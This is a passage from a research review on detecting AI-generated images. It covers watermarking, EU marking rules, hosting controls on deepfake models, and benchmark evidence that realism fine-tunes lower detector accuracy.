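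Inferring a small total variation distance (TV) from how images look to people is also risky. Livernoche and colleagues showed each of 100 people 12 photographs and 12 synthetic images. People identified images from Google's Imagen 3 as synthetic 49% of the time, which the researchers equate with guessing. But the same people wrongly flagged only 28% of the real photographs, so their balanced accuracy was about 60%, somewhat better than guessing. A detector that the researchers had trained on images from the same generators labelled every image in the survey correctly. This shows that real and synthetic images can differ in ways most people miss, though not that the detector would catch images from an unfamiliar generator.

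These differences may be tiny and spread across the whole picture. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) measures how the statistics of small patches in an image differ from those of real images, then combines the results into one score. Higher resolution can give a detector more evidence. When Aczel and colleagues trained generators on small medical images, detectors were most accurate at the highest resolution tested, 128 by 128 pixels.

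Several images from one source provide more evidence still. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that, for any gap above zero, enough independent samples make detection reliable. If TV is 0.2, for example, the best test might flag 60% of generated images and 40% of photographs. That test is a poor guide to one picture, but if an account has posted 25 pictures, all generated or all photographed, the majority verdict will be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 pictures about 98%. This assumes that the test's errors are independent, which they may not be for pictures from a single fine-tune. Combining results also can't help a newsroom that has only one photograph from an unknown sender.

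*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) is too optimistic. It concludes that it is always possible to tell real images from generated ones because the gap between them stays above some positive amount. The paper assumes this gap, and even a gap of 0.01, which would be useless in practice, would satisfy the assumption.

Hashmi and colleagues are right about memorised images. If a camera and a generator could both have produced an image, nobody can be certain of its origin from the pixels. But a detector can still have a low error rate if such images are rare. The theoretical limit therefore cannot settle the dispute between detection and certification, which requires measurements on actual generators. A realism fine-tune might fix the skin and lighting that people notice but leave the original decoder's traces in place, in which case TV would fall by less than the pictures' appearance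 suggests.

### Mark images where they are made

A watermark avoids this limit by deliberately making generated images differ from photographs. TV can then be close to 1 even if no one can see the difference.

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues argue for watermarking generated images because detectors raise too many false alarms. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, the best detector they knew of would wrongly flag about ten million a day if it were set to catch half of the generated ones. Better detectors have appeared since, but at that scale even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

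With a watermark, the operator can calculate the false-positive rate in advance. Stable Signature hides a 48-bit code in each image. In an unmarked photograph, each bit should match the code by chance half the time, so the probability that 41 or more bits match is about three in ten million. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can require more matching bits, but will then miss more marked images that people have cropped or compressed.

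Users of open weights can skip separate watermarking code, so Fernandez and colleagues retrain the decoder itself to watermark every image it produces. The watermark survives fine-tuning that changes only the denoiser. Hashmi and colleagues reply that people can remove watermarks from open-weight models by further fine-tuning. If so, the method would still mark images from users who have no wish to deceive, which would help sort ordinary AI pictures but would not stop a determined forger.

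Marking also does little if developers can skip it, which is the argument for making it compulsory. *Recital 133* of the EU's AI Act, part of the reasoning that accompanies the law, says that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content. It lists misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as risks, and concludes that the law should require providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Regulators can also find a company that releases a model more easily than they can find the people who run it at home.

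Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission vice-president, says that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Such a right would cover harmless pictures as well as deceptive ones, so it supports marking both. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the marking and labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market, and a voluntary code helps companies comply.

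Marking AI images is compatible with certifying real ones. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* favours tools that can show either that a camera captured something or that AI made it. But some fakes look like ordinary unmarked pictures when marking is incomplete, and gaps in certification leave some real photographs looking as doubtful as fakes.

### Act where people release and share models

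*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that research and regulation have focused on the spread of images and neglected the models that produce them. The researchers studied fine-tunes that reproduce a particular person's face, usually a woman's, with no sign that she had agreed. Anyone who downloads one can make unlimited images with it, so removing a model from public view could prevent more harm than removing pictures one at a time.

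They also argue that acting here is practical because distribution is concentrated. They found almost 35,000 such models available for public download, most on one site, Civitai, and report that a small group of people often makes them. Model hosts could enforce their own terms more consistently, ban repeat offenders and ask for evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person. They could also require a watermark in every uploaded image model, which would put pressure on fine-tuners whom a rule for large companies might miss. Developers could filter sexual material out of the training data, and regulators could act against people who make or use non-consensual models.

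Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have limits, since people can fine-tune a model at home, share it privately and remove its safeguards without any host seeing it. Their proposals are meant to make the models harder to find and less popular on the mainstream internet rather than eliminate them.

The argument is also weaker for realism fine-tunes than for the models they studied. A model trained on one woman's face without her consent has an identifiable victim, and a host can often recognise it from its name. Boreal, the adapter for ordinary-looking snapshots, depicts nobody in particular. A host would find no obvious reason on its model card to remove it, and it can help an illustrator as well as someone forging a news photograph. A host could require it to carry a mark or a warning, but would have to base a ban on what some users might do with it.

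### The case for open release

Defenders of open release want a model judged by the risk it adds, not by everything someone could do with it. Kapoor and colleagues, who include researchers at Hugging Face, Meta and several universities, call this marginal risk and compare it with what people could already do using closed models or older tools. They say an assessment should identify the threat and who poses it, describe the risk and defences that would exist without open models, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state its assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete.

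The approach doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases in detail, and judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. People had long made such images in Photoshop, and an earlier Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people create a fine-tune for one specific person, which others could then use with little skill. Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of general-purpose image models, since many run on a phone or laptop. They considered a crackdown on models tailored to this abuse both feasible and justified, a view close to that of Hawkins and colleagues.

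Kapoor and colleagues did not work through the case of fake news photographs. A realism fine-tune may add little risk there through appearance alone, because in Ye and colleagues' comparison the best closed models of late 2025 produced images that looked about as real as those from the best fine-tunes of FLUX.1. The added risk therefore depends mostly on how well closed services' safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. They also acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so a finding of high added risk would not by itself show that a developer should have withheld the weights.

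Defenders of open release can also point out that people trying to identify synthetic images need the weights. Park and Owens trained their detectors on public models, and Hashmi and colleagues need full access to a generator to test whether it could have produced a picture. They write that private generators "remain an unavoidable coverage gap". This need conflicts with stricter hosting rules, because a host that deletes an adapter may also take it away from detector developers while copies continue to circulate. Hosts could avoid this by keeping removed models available to researchers.

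Defenders' need for weights is a better argument for keeping released models accessible than for releasing new ones. A new public model gives defenders something to study, but it also gives everyone else a new way to generate images without logs. Whether defenders benefit overall depends on how quickly they can use the weights and how many people would otherwise have used private models.

### The facts in dispute

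Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to balance the freedom to modify software against a right to know where a picture came from. Much of it is about facts, such as how much a detector's accuracy falls when a familiar model is fine-tuned for realism, and whether training the detector on thousands of public models makes up for that loss on models released later.

The main unknown for certification is how many real photographs could qualify. Signing at capture leaves out pictures from older cameras, and the signed record has to survive editing and uploading. Hashmi and colleagues' test leaves out every photograph that a generator can closely reproduce, and there should be more of these as generators improve. If only a small share of genuine pictures can get a certificate, the lack of one will be weak evidence that a picture is synthetic, but viewers may still distrust pictures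 without one.

The case for marking depends on whether a watermark in the decoder survives hobbyists' routine fine-tuning, and whether a legal duty on providers extends to someone who publishes a 22-megabyte adapter. The case for hosting controls depends on how many people would stop using a model after the large sites removed it, rather than find it elsewhere.

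## Whether realism fine-tunes lower detector accuracy

Most detectors that can recognise a base model's images are less accurate on images made with a realism adapter, often by 10 points or more of balanced accuracy. A few hardly change, and one improves. The best evidence is a benchmark in which Hashmi and colleagues ran twenty detectors on images from ten models, including FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 with and without realism adapters.

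### Base models beside their realism adapters

For each pairing of a detector and an image model, the researchers used 100 real photographs and 100 images generated from matching prompts. They resized and cropped every picture to 512 by 512 pixels so that detectors could not use image size to tell real from generated, and ran each detector with its published weights and its own cut-off. The adapters were XLabs AI's Realism LoRA and kudzueye's Boreal for FLUX.1, and a later version of Boreal for FLUX.2. The table shows balanced accuracy (50% is chance) for four of the five detectors that did best on FLUX.1.

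| Detector | FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 with Realism LoRA | Boreal FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 | Boreal FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 97.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% | 95.0% | 70.5% |
| D3 | 96.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| OmniAID | 89.5% | 86.0% | 57.0% | 72.0% | 57.5% |
| FerretNet | 93.5% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Every adapter lowered the accuracy of SICA, D3 and OmniAID, and Boreal lowered it more than the Realism LoRA did. FerretNet was more accurate with every adapter.

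With so few images, chance alone can move these figures. If b is the balanced accuracy, written as a fraction, its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is at most:

√( b(1 − b) / 200 )

The standard error is 1.2 points at a score of 97%, 2.1 points at 90.5% and 3.2 points at 70.5%. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For SICA's fall from 97.0% to 90.5%, this is about 2.4 points. The 6.5-point fall is 2.7 times that, which would rarely happen by chance.

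By the same calculation, the accuracy of SICA, D3 and OmniAID fell by at least three standard errors with Boreal on both FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. D3's loss with the Realism LoRA is about as clear. OmniAID's 3.5-point loss with that adapter could easily be chance, as could FerretNet's 1.5-point gain. FerretNet's gain with Boreal is borderline on FLUX.1, at 4.5 points, but too large to dismiss as chance on FLUX.2, at 11.5 points.

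Balanced accuracy understates how many more synthetic images detectors miss when an adapter is used. An adapter cannot change how a detector scores real photographs. If Hashmi and colleagues used the same 100 photographs for a base model and its adapter, as their fixed random seed suggests, the whole drop in balanced accuracy comes from the synthetic images, and recall falls by twice as much. SICA's 97.0% on FLUX.1 means it got at most six of the 200 images wrong. Its recall would have been at least 94% on FLUX.1 but only 59% to 65% on Boreal FLUX.1. OmniAID's recall would have dropped by 65 points.

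The other sixteen detectors broadly fit the same pattern, although many had little accuracy to lose. Ten of the twenty scored below 60% on FLUX.1. Of the ten that scored higher, eight did worse with the Realism LoRA and seven did worse with Boreal. On average, those ten lost about 7 points with the Realism LoRA and 10 with Boreal. Eleven detectors scored above 60% on FLUX.2. Nine of them did worse with Boreal, and the eleven lost an average of about 11 points.

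Boreal was not the harder adapter for every detector. The accuracy of DGS-Net, which fine-tunes the vision model CLIP, fell from 92.5% on FLUX.1 to 66.5% with the Realism LoRA, but only to 84.5% with Boreal. An adapter's effect on one detector therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

### Why detectors disagree

Detectors rely on different features of an image, and a realism adapter may change some of these more than others. FerretNet measures how pixels depend on their neighbours. NPR detects traces of upsampling, the step in which a network enlarges a small grid into a full-size picture. FreqNet uses mainly fine, high-frequency detail. SICA, OmniAID and DEAR build on large pretrained vision models, which respond to a picture's content and style as well as its fine texture. D3 compares each image with a distorted copy of itself.

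On FLUX.1, neither adapter changed the accuracy of FerretNet, NPR or FreqNet by more than five percentage points, but DEAR's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 69.0% with the Realism LoRA and to 56.5% with Boreal.

One possible explanation is that the adapters change only the denoiser, so the decoder's traces remain for some detectors to find. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) describes training a detector to tell real photographs from copies that had been run through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder. Each copy showed the same scene as its original, so the detector had to learn the autoencoder's traces.

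AlignedForensics illustrates how specific decoder traces can be. *LoRC* (2026) reports that its balanced accuracy was 97% to 99% on Midjourney and four versions of Stable Diffusion, but about 50% on DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 and Adobe's Firefly. If detection depends on decoder traces, a detector like this that has learned FLUX.1's decoder should do equally well on FLUX.1 with and without Boreal. Running that comparison would be a good test of the explanation.

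Hashmi and colleagues' results support it only in part. AllPatchesMatter, which searches every patch of an image for artefacts, fell from 85.5% on FLUX.2 to 64.5% with Boreal. DGS-Net lost only 6 points with Boreal, although it builds on a large vision model. AEROBLADE measures how well an autoencoder reproduces an image, so its results should have been informative, but at its standard cut-off it put nearly every picture in the same class and scored 50% throughout.

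NPR's stable accuracy also seems to come from flagging too many images. It scored exactly 80.0% on FLUX.1, Boreal FLUX.1, FLUX.2, Boreal FLUX.2 and a 2026 model called HiDream-O1. The simplest explanation is that it flagged all the synthetic images in each set, along with 40 of the 100 photographs. A detector that flags so many images is hard to fool with a fine-tune, but its false alarms on real photographs would make it useless to a newsroom.

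That leaves FerretNet as the main exception, but it flagged only 40 of the 1,000 synthetic images in Hashmi and colleagues' separate 2,000-image test. Those synthetic images came from six models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5. In the smaller benchmark, FerretNet scored 98.5% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so something other than the choice of model must have changed between the two tests.

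File compression is one possible cause of lower detector accuracy, because it erases the small pixel patterns that detectors like FerretNet need. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained eleven detectors and tested them before and after saving the test images as compressed JPEGs. NPR's average recall fell from 41.9% to 0.2%, and FreqNet's from 66.4% to 1.4%. The recall of a detector built on CLIP fell less, from 71.5% to 33.0%. FerretNet was not among the eleven, but it uses features similar to those of NPR and FreqNet. The detectors that handle realism adapters best may therefore do worst on images that have been compressed in an ordinary upload to a website.

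### The fall from 99.5% to 76%

Hashmi and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their benchmark, reporting in their abstract that detection accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76% across four years of image models. According to the caption of their opening chart, these figures are the best accuracy among detectors available when each model came out, and the 76% is for models from 2026. Their detailed results do not support this.

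The table below gives the highest score on each image model, first among all twenty detectors and then among PROBE, SICA and D3, which Hashmi and colleagues name as the three best.

| Image model | Year | Best of all twenty | Best of PROBE, SICA and D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 99.5% (PROBE) | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 96.0% (SICA) | 96.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 98.5% (D3, FerretNet and SICA) | 98.5% |
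| FLUX.1 | 2024 | 97.0% (SICA) | 97.0% |
| FLUX.1 with Realism LoRA | 2024 | 95.0% (FerretNet) | 90.5% |
| Boreal FLUX.1 | 2024 | 98.0% (FerretNet) | 81.0% |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | 95.0% (DGS-Net and SICA) | 95.0% |
| Boreal FLUX.2 | 2025 | 98.5% (FerretNet) | 76.0% |
| HiDream-O1 | 2026 | 98.0% (FerretNet and SICA) | 98.0% |
| GPT Image-2 | 2026 | 99.5% (FerretNet) | 84.0% |

The 99.5% is the score of PROBE, a detector from 2026, on a model released four years earlier. The 76% is D3's score on Boreal FLUX.2, a realism adapter from 2025. FerretNet, also from 2025, scored 98.5% on the same model, and DGS-Net and NPR scored 89.0% and 80.0%. The best score among all twenty detectors on each model does not decline as the models get newer. The lowest of these best scores is 95.0%, and the newest model, OpenAI's GPT Image-2, ties with the oldest for the highest.

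Even among the three favoured detectors, accuracy does not fall steadily over time. It was 98.0% on HiDream-O1, from 2026, and two of its three lowest values were on the two versions of Boreal. The 76% is therefore better evidence about realism adapters than about change over time.

Comparisons between the older and newer image models are also unreliable because the photographs used to test the detectors were not always the same. DGS-Net scored 42.5% on Stable Diffusion 3, or 85 of 200 images, so it judged at most 85 photographs correctly. It scored 95.0% on FLUX.2, so it judged at least 90 correctly. The two sets of photographs must have differed, either in content or in how the researchers processed them. FerretNet, FreqNet, NPR and DGS-Net all gained between 37 and 52 points from Stable Diffusion 3 to 3.5, which the same company released in the same year. A change in the files is a more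 likely cause than a change in the image model. This problem does not affect comparisons between the FLUX models and their adapters in the same way, because all of them come after the jump in scores.

Someone checking a picture rarely knows which model made it, and so cannot pick the best detector for that model. An operator who has to choose one detector can limit the worst case by choosing the one with the highest minimum score. Across the ten models, that was D3, whose lowest score was 76.0%. SICA's lowest was 70.0%, OmniAID's 50.5% and FerretNet's 49.0%, and none of the other sixteen detectors had a lowest score above 57%.

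Outside evidence also suggests that some recent models are harder to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested twelve detectors, some retrained by its researchers, on images from models missing from the training data. The best scored 99.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 98.0 on Flux, but no detector scored above 83.4 on the open-weight Z-Image or 76.4 on GPT-Image-2. The test did not include FerretNet, so the results do not contradict its 99.5% on GPT-Image-2, but they suggest that its success there is unusual.

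### FLUX.1 Krea and preference training

Adapters are the easiest fine-tunes to compare with their base models, but some of the best-known realism fine-tunes, such as FLUX.1 Krea, change the model's weights. *SSAFE* (2026) reports tests of four detectors that share one design but were trained on different image collections. All four scored lower on FLUX.1 Krea than on FLUX.1-dev. The smallest drop was from 98.8 to 95.8, and the largest was from 56.4 to 46.3.

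Some older detectors scored far lower on FLUX.1 Krea than on FLUX.1-dev. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), under a test condition labelled "pix", NPR dropped from 94.4 on FLUX.1-dev to 50.8 on FLUX.1 Krea, and AIDE dropped from 99.1 to 50.4. FGTS and ARA, two newer detectors that use large vision models, lost 9 and 13 points.

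This is nearly the reverse of the pattern with adapters, where NPR hardly changed and several detectors built on vision models lost the most. FLUX.1 Krea shares the FLUX.1 design, so a theory about decoder traces does not readily explain NPR's large drop. NPR also scored 50.2 on FLUX Pro and 96.6 on images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and this order has no obvious connection with realism. Differences in how the researchers obtained and saved the files may help explain these results too.

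Ye and colleagues compare training methods more directly. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev in several ways and scored the resulting images with Effort, a detector they had not used in training. The score is the average probability that Effort assigned to a test image being real, so a higher score means the images were harder to detect. The table also gives scores from OmniAID, a detector they used to train RealGen.

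| Model | Effort | OmniAID |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.85 | 21.32 |
| FLUX.1-dev with PickScore training | 12.75 | not given |
| FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 training | 11.46 | not given |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 18.42 | 32.44 |
| SRPO | 24.73 | 40.09 |
| RealGen | 31.71 | 37.85 |
| RealGen with prompt rewriting | 38.35 | 47.20 |

Ordinary preference training did not make the images harder to detect. If each model produced one image for each of the benchmark's 1,000 captions, the standard error of the difference between two of the lowest scores is at most about 1.5 points. The 2.1-point drop after PickScore training could then be due to chance, but the 3.4-point drop after HPSv2.1 training probably is not. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its researchers trained image models on a range of reward models and found that the images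 often contained more artefacts even as their reward scores rose, which may make them easier to detect.

The fine-tunes aimed at realism all raised the Effort score. RealGen's developers trained it on detectors' scores, so its gain is unsurprising, although the gain carried over to a detector they had held out. SRPO is more informative because its training involved no detector. Its Effort score was still 10 points above that of FLUX.1-dev, and OmniAID rated its images as slightly more likely to be real than RealGen's, even though RealGen was trained against OmniAID. Developers can therefore make a model's images harder to detect without intending to.

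An image can look realistic and still be detected as synthetic. GPT-5 rated GPT-Image-1's images as far more realistic than FLUX.1-dev's, but the detector Effort gave GPT-Image-1 a score of only 5.70, the lowest of any model in the comparison.

These scores cannot be converted into accuracy. An average of 31.71 still leans towards "synthetic", and a fair test would also need Effort's scores on real photographs. Effort is also inconsistent across test sets. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), its recall was 97.0% on Synthbuster but 15.1% on RRD. The score comparison is good evidence that the training method matters, but weak evidence of how many images an operator would miss.

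### Earlier tests on Stable Diffusion

Researchers had seen similar losses before FLUX. In *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors on images from sixteen versions of Stable Diffusion that users had customised and shared online. Eight of these versions used LoRA adapters and eight were full fine-tunes, and the researchers generated 1,000 images with each. They left the eighth detector in their study out of this test because it works only on faces.

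They measured the loss relative to each detector's original recall:

loss = (R₁ − R₂) / R₁

R₁ is the recall on images from the model used to train the detector, and R₂ is the recall on images from a customised model. Averaged over the sixteen models, the detectors lost between 19.69% and 53.92% of their original recall. The detector with the smallest loss, which uses frequency patterns, had a recall of 88.8% on images from the model used to train it and 71.3% on images from the customised models. The largest losses were among detectors built on convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition.

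The study by Abdullah and colleagues is relevant to realism fine-tunes but did not isolate their effect. The detectors were trained on images from Realistic Vision, a realism fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the test measures how well a detector trained on one fine-tune handles others. Several of the full fine-tunes aimed at photographic realism, but many of the adapters made simpler changes, such as adjusting brightness, contrast or sharpness. For the CLIP-based detector UnivCLIP, the adapters caused an average loss of 42.66%, more than the full fine-tunes did. If realism were the main cause, the full fine-tunes would probably have caused the larger loss. A likelier explanation is that detectors struggle with images that differ from their training images, since the photographic fine-tunes had more in common with Realistic Vision.

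The same study supports the idea that detectors rely on different features. The frequency detector caught 71.3% of the customised models' images on average, and UnivCLIP caught 68.6%. If their misses were unrelated, flagging every image that either detector flagged would catch about 91%. Abdullah and colleagues tried this and caught 90.0%, but with more false alarms. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, about 17% of the images flagged by the combination were real, compared with about 10% for UnivCLIP alone.

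A smaller experiment tested a realism adapter directly. Jiang (2024), in *Addressing Vulnerabilities in AI-Image Detection*, trained a simple neural network to detect Stable Diffusion 2.1 images, then trained an adapter on 5,000 photographs to make the generator's output more photorealistic. With the adapter, the network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.3%, and its recall from 98.1% to 78.2%. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, too small to show skin texture or most of the other details that realism fine-tunes change.

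Jiang also tested the same network on images from other versions of Stable Diffusion without any adapter. Its recall was 71.4% on version 1.4 and 76.2% on version 3.0, slightly lower than with the realism adapter. A small amount of fine-tuning reduced this detector's recall about as much as a switch to a different release.

### Realism or unfamiliarity

The Stable Diffusion tests raise the possibility that realism has little to do with the drop in accuracy, and that any fine-tune would cause errors in a detector that was not trained on its images. The clearest test would compare realism adapters with adapters of similar size that teach the model something else, such as a different style of photography. Hashmi and colleagues' benchmark does not include this comparison.

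There is some evidence that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the lower accuracy. D3 dates from 2025, so its developers could not have trained it on HiDream-O1, which came out in 2026. Yet it scored 91.5% on that model and only 76.0% on Boreal FLUX.2. SICA scored 98.0% on HiDream-O1 and 70.5% on Boreal FLUX.2. Both detectors were therefore less accurate on Boreal FLUX.2, a small adapter on a known family of models, than on an entirely different model. However, SICA scored about as low on GPT Image-2 (70.0%), so its low accuracy is not limited to realism adapters.

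Ye and colleagues' results also support this. PickScore and HPSv2.1 training also produced unfamiliar versions of FLUX.1-dev, but their images were no harder for Effort to detect. The fine-tunes with higher scores were those that human or model judges rated as more realistic. Together, these findings make it likely that some detectors use features that realism fine-tunes remove, such as smooth skin or blurred backgrounds.

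### Images that people choose to post

Benchmarks usually include whatever a model produces, not just the images people like enough to share. Li and colleagues collected synthetic images from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, where people post work from many models. The detector SAFE flagged 99.8% of their FLUX.1-dev test images but only 8.5% of the images from these sites. The CLIP-based detector's recall fell from 86.6% to 51.2%. Fine-tunes may explain part of these drops, but so may compression, which reduced SAFE's average recall to zero in the same study.

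*REALIS* (2026) compared how well detectors handled ordinary synthetic images and a curated "Expert" set of difficult ones. It used the same real photographs each time, so only the synthetic images could change the result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average score of detectors used as published fell from 0.72 on the ordinary images to 0.54 on the Expert set. Detectors fine-tuned on the dataset's own images fell from 0.87 to 0.65. If someone generates fifty pictures with a realism adapter and posts the most convincing one, that picture may therefore be harder to detect than the detectors' average score on the adapter's images suggests.

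## Whether detectors can keep up by training on more generators

If detectors miss a realism fine-tune's images partly because their training included nothing similar, one remedy is to train them on more generators. Boreal and FLUX.1 Krea are public, so detector developers can use them to make as many training images as they need. Research groups have tried several versions of this since 2024, and most report large gains on generators left out of training. Benchmarks from October and November 2026 test how far such gains carry over to newer generators and to fakes circulated online.

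### How developers train a detector, and the shortcuts it learns

Most recent detectors start from a general-purpose vision model that has already learned from millions of pictures. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that an image is synthetic. They then feed it labelled images, with y = 1 for synthetic and y = 0 for real, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss:

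L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A synthetic image that gets a p of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.3. Because the loss doesn't depend on why an answer is right, training will exploit any difference between the two sets of files, including differences that have nothing to do with image generation.

Most photographs online are JPEGs, while researchers often save generated images in the lossless PNG format. A detector trained on both can learn to separate them by traces of JPEG compression, and will then mistake any fake saved as a JPEG for a photograph. GenImage, a widely used collection of images from eight generators, has a compression bias, so Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, saved all its synthetic images at one JPEG quality before testing detectors on them. Image size can mislead a detector too. Livernoche and colleagues left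 out photographs smaller than 512 by 512 pixels because compression artefacts in small pictures made detection artificially easy. A detector may also learn to rely on subject matter if, for example, the photographs show streets and the synthetic images show dragons.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers tried to close off these shortcuts. They had a language model turn each photograph into a prompt, generated synthetic images from the prompts, and matched these to the photographs in resolution, shape and JPEG quality. The data covered 42 generators, but the training portion included only 20, all open. The organisers kept images from most of the best open models, such as Qwen-Image, and from the closed ones for later stages. They also put half of the validation and test images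 through one to five distortions in a row, drawn from 36 types such as blur, noise and compression.

Despite this careful design, the training and test images did not fully match. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose team came third, noticed in *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with Lora-based Pairwise Training* that the training images tended to be large and show whole scenes, while some test images showed only a fragment. They cropped and resized their training images to compensate. They also trained the detector on a clean and a distorted copy of each image together, and penalized it for treating the two differently.

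Researchers disagree about how much it helps to match the subject matter of real and synthetic training images. Park and Owens trained detectors on synthetic images paired either with the photographs whose captions were used as prompts or with unrelated photographs, and found only marginal differences. They argue that strict matching matters less when the dataset is large enough.

### Training on thousands of community models

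Park and Owens's dataset, Community Forensics, is the largest test of the idea that detectors need to train on a wide variety of generators. It has about 400 images from each of 4,763 community models, mostly adaptations of Stable Diffusion, and 774,000 images from 19 models hand-picked to cover other designs. Park and Owens trained a detector on these images and an equal number of real ones, then tested it on 21 generators it had not seen, including DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6, FLUX.1 and Imagen 3.

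The detector's accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 81.8% for one trained on GenImage and 51% to 54% for two older detectors. The amount of data and the kinds of generator matter as well as the number of generators. Park and Owens used the same procedure to train another detector on an existing collection of 140 generators, and its accuracy was only 56.2%. That collection has 140,000 images, a tenth as many as GenImage.

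A more controlled experiment fixed the training set at 100,000 synthetic images and varied the number of community models that generated them from 3 to 3,333. Detection performance rose steadily with the number of models and began to level off beyond about 1,000. Performance also improved on images from GANs, an older kind of generator, although every model in these training sets used latent diffusion. In a related test, detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen models beat detectors trained on ten popular ones at every dataset size. The gap was wider in accuracy, which depends on the cut-off for calling an image synthetic, than in a measure that ignores the cut-off, so variety may also help to set the cut-off correctly.

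Many of the community models are fine-tunes, and adding close relatives of the same base model still helped, which is encouraging for detecting realism fine-tunes. But the gains shrank as more models were added, which suggests that another thousand fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion would help little, though models with new designs may help more. On images from commercial generators, a detector trained on images from the 19 hand-picked models did about as well as one trained on images from all 4,763 community models, even though its training set was less than half the size. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

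Some of the measured accuracy could come from file formats, since Park and Owens saved nearly all the generated images as PNGs and kept photographs in their original formats. They applied random JPEG compression during training, which should have made this shortcut less useful. Even taken at face value, 89.2% accuracy means roughly one error in nine images. Park and Owens consider such error rates too high for many critical uses and do not intend people to deploy detectors trained on the dataset.

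### Recent generators and crowdsourced fakes

Livernoche and colleagues put more weight on how recent and realistic the generators are. Their dataset, OpenFake, has 963,000 synthetic images from models such as Imagen 4, GPT Image 1 and FLUX.1, along with ten community fine-tunes and adapters of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev. They trained a fairly small vision model, SwinV2-Small, on it. The detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of real images and caught more than 99% of the synthetic images from each generator in the training data.

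The results for Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev include the community versions, so a detector can learn to recognise fine-tunes when its developers train on them. The test did not cover fine-tunes that the developers left out of the training data, though it did cover six full generators that they left out. Recall was at least 96.8% on five of these generators but only 70.1% on Recraft v3.

Livernoche and colleagues also collected pictures from X, Reddit and Bluesky around the 2025 Canadian federal election and labelled 1,057 as real and 163 as synthetic. The detector flagged 86.5% of the synthetic pictures and 2.4% of the real ones. The same network trained on GenImage flagged only 4.3% of the synthetic pictures, so the improvement came from the training data. This is the best evidence that newer training images help outside the laboratory. However, the researchers labelled the pictures using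 inspection, reverse image search and the surrounding text, and discarded those they were unsure about. They acknowledge that discarding these pictures may have removed some of the hardest fakes.

These results do not measure the contribution of the public platform, where people submit fakes that fool the current detector. Cao and colleagues tested a similar idea with an automatic source of difficult examples.

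### Matched pairs and deliberately hard examples

Another approach needs only one generator. Developers train the detector to tell photographs from a diffusion model's copies of them, so it has fewer incidental differences to rely on. Two such detectors, B-Free and DDA, learned from photographs reproduced with Stable Diffusion 2.1. When Cao and colleagues ran seven benchmarks, the two detectors averaged 89.3% and 88.1% balanced accuracy. Six detectors trained on ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images averaged between 61.0% and 70.9%. Pairing photographs with copies is responsible for only part of that gap, because the detectors also use different vision models.

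Cao and colleagues' method, PROBE, uses a detector's mistakes to steer an image generator towards realistic pictures that the detector tends to misjudge. It then trains the detector further on those pictures, labelled as synthetic, together with ordinary real and synthetic images. Across the seven benchmarks, this raised the average balanced accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network, from 63.5% to 78.1%. The average for DINOv2, a stronger pretrained vision model that had already learned from reproduced photographs, rose from 87.4% to 93.9%.

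The difficulty of the examples mattered more than their number. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images made from the same prompts improved ResNet-50 by 4.6 points, while adding the hard ones improved it by 13.1. Later rounds yielded fewer useful mistakes, with the second adding 1.3 points and the third 0.7. Spreading the same number of hard examples across three generators raised the average from 78.1% to 80.2%.

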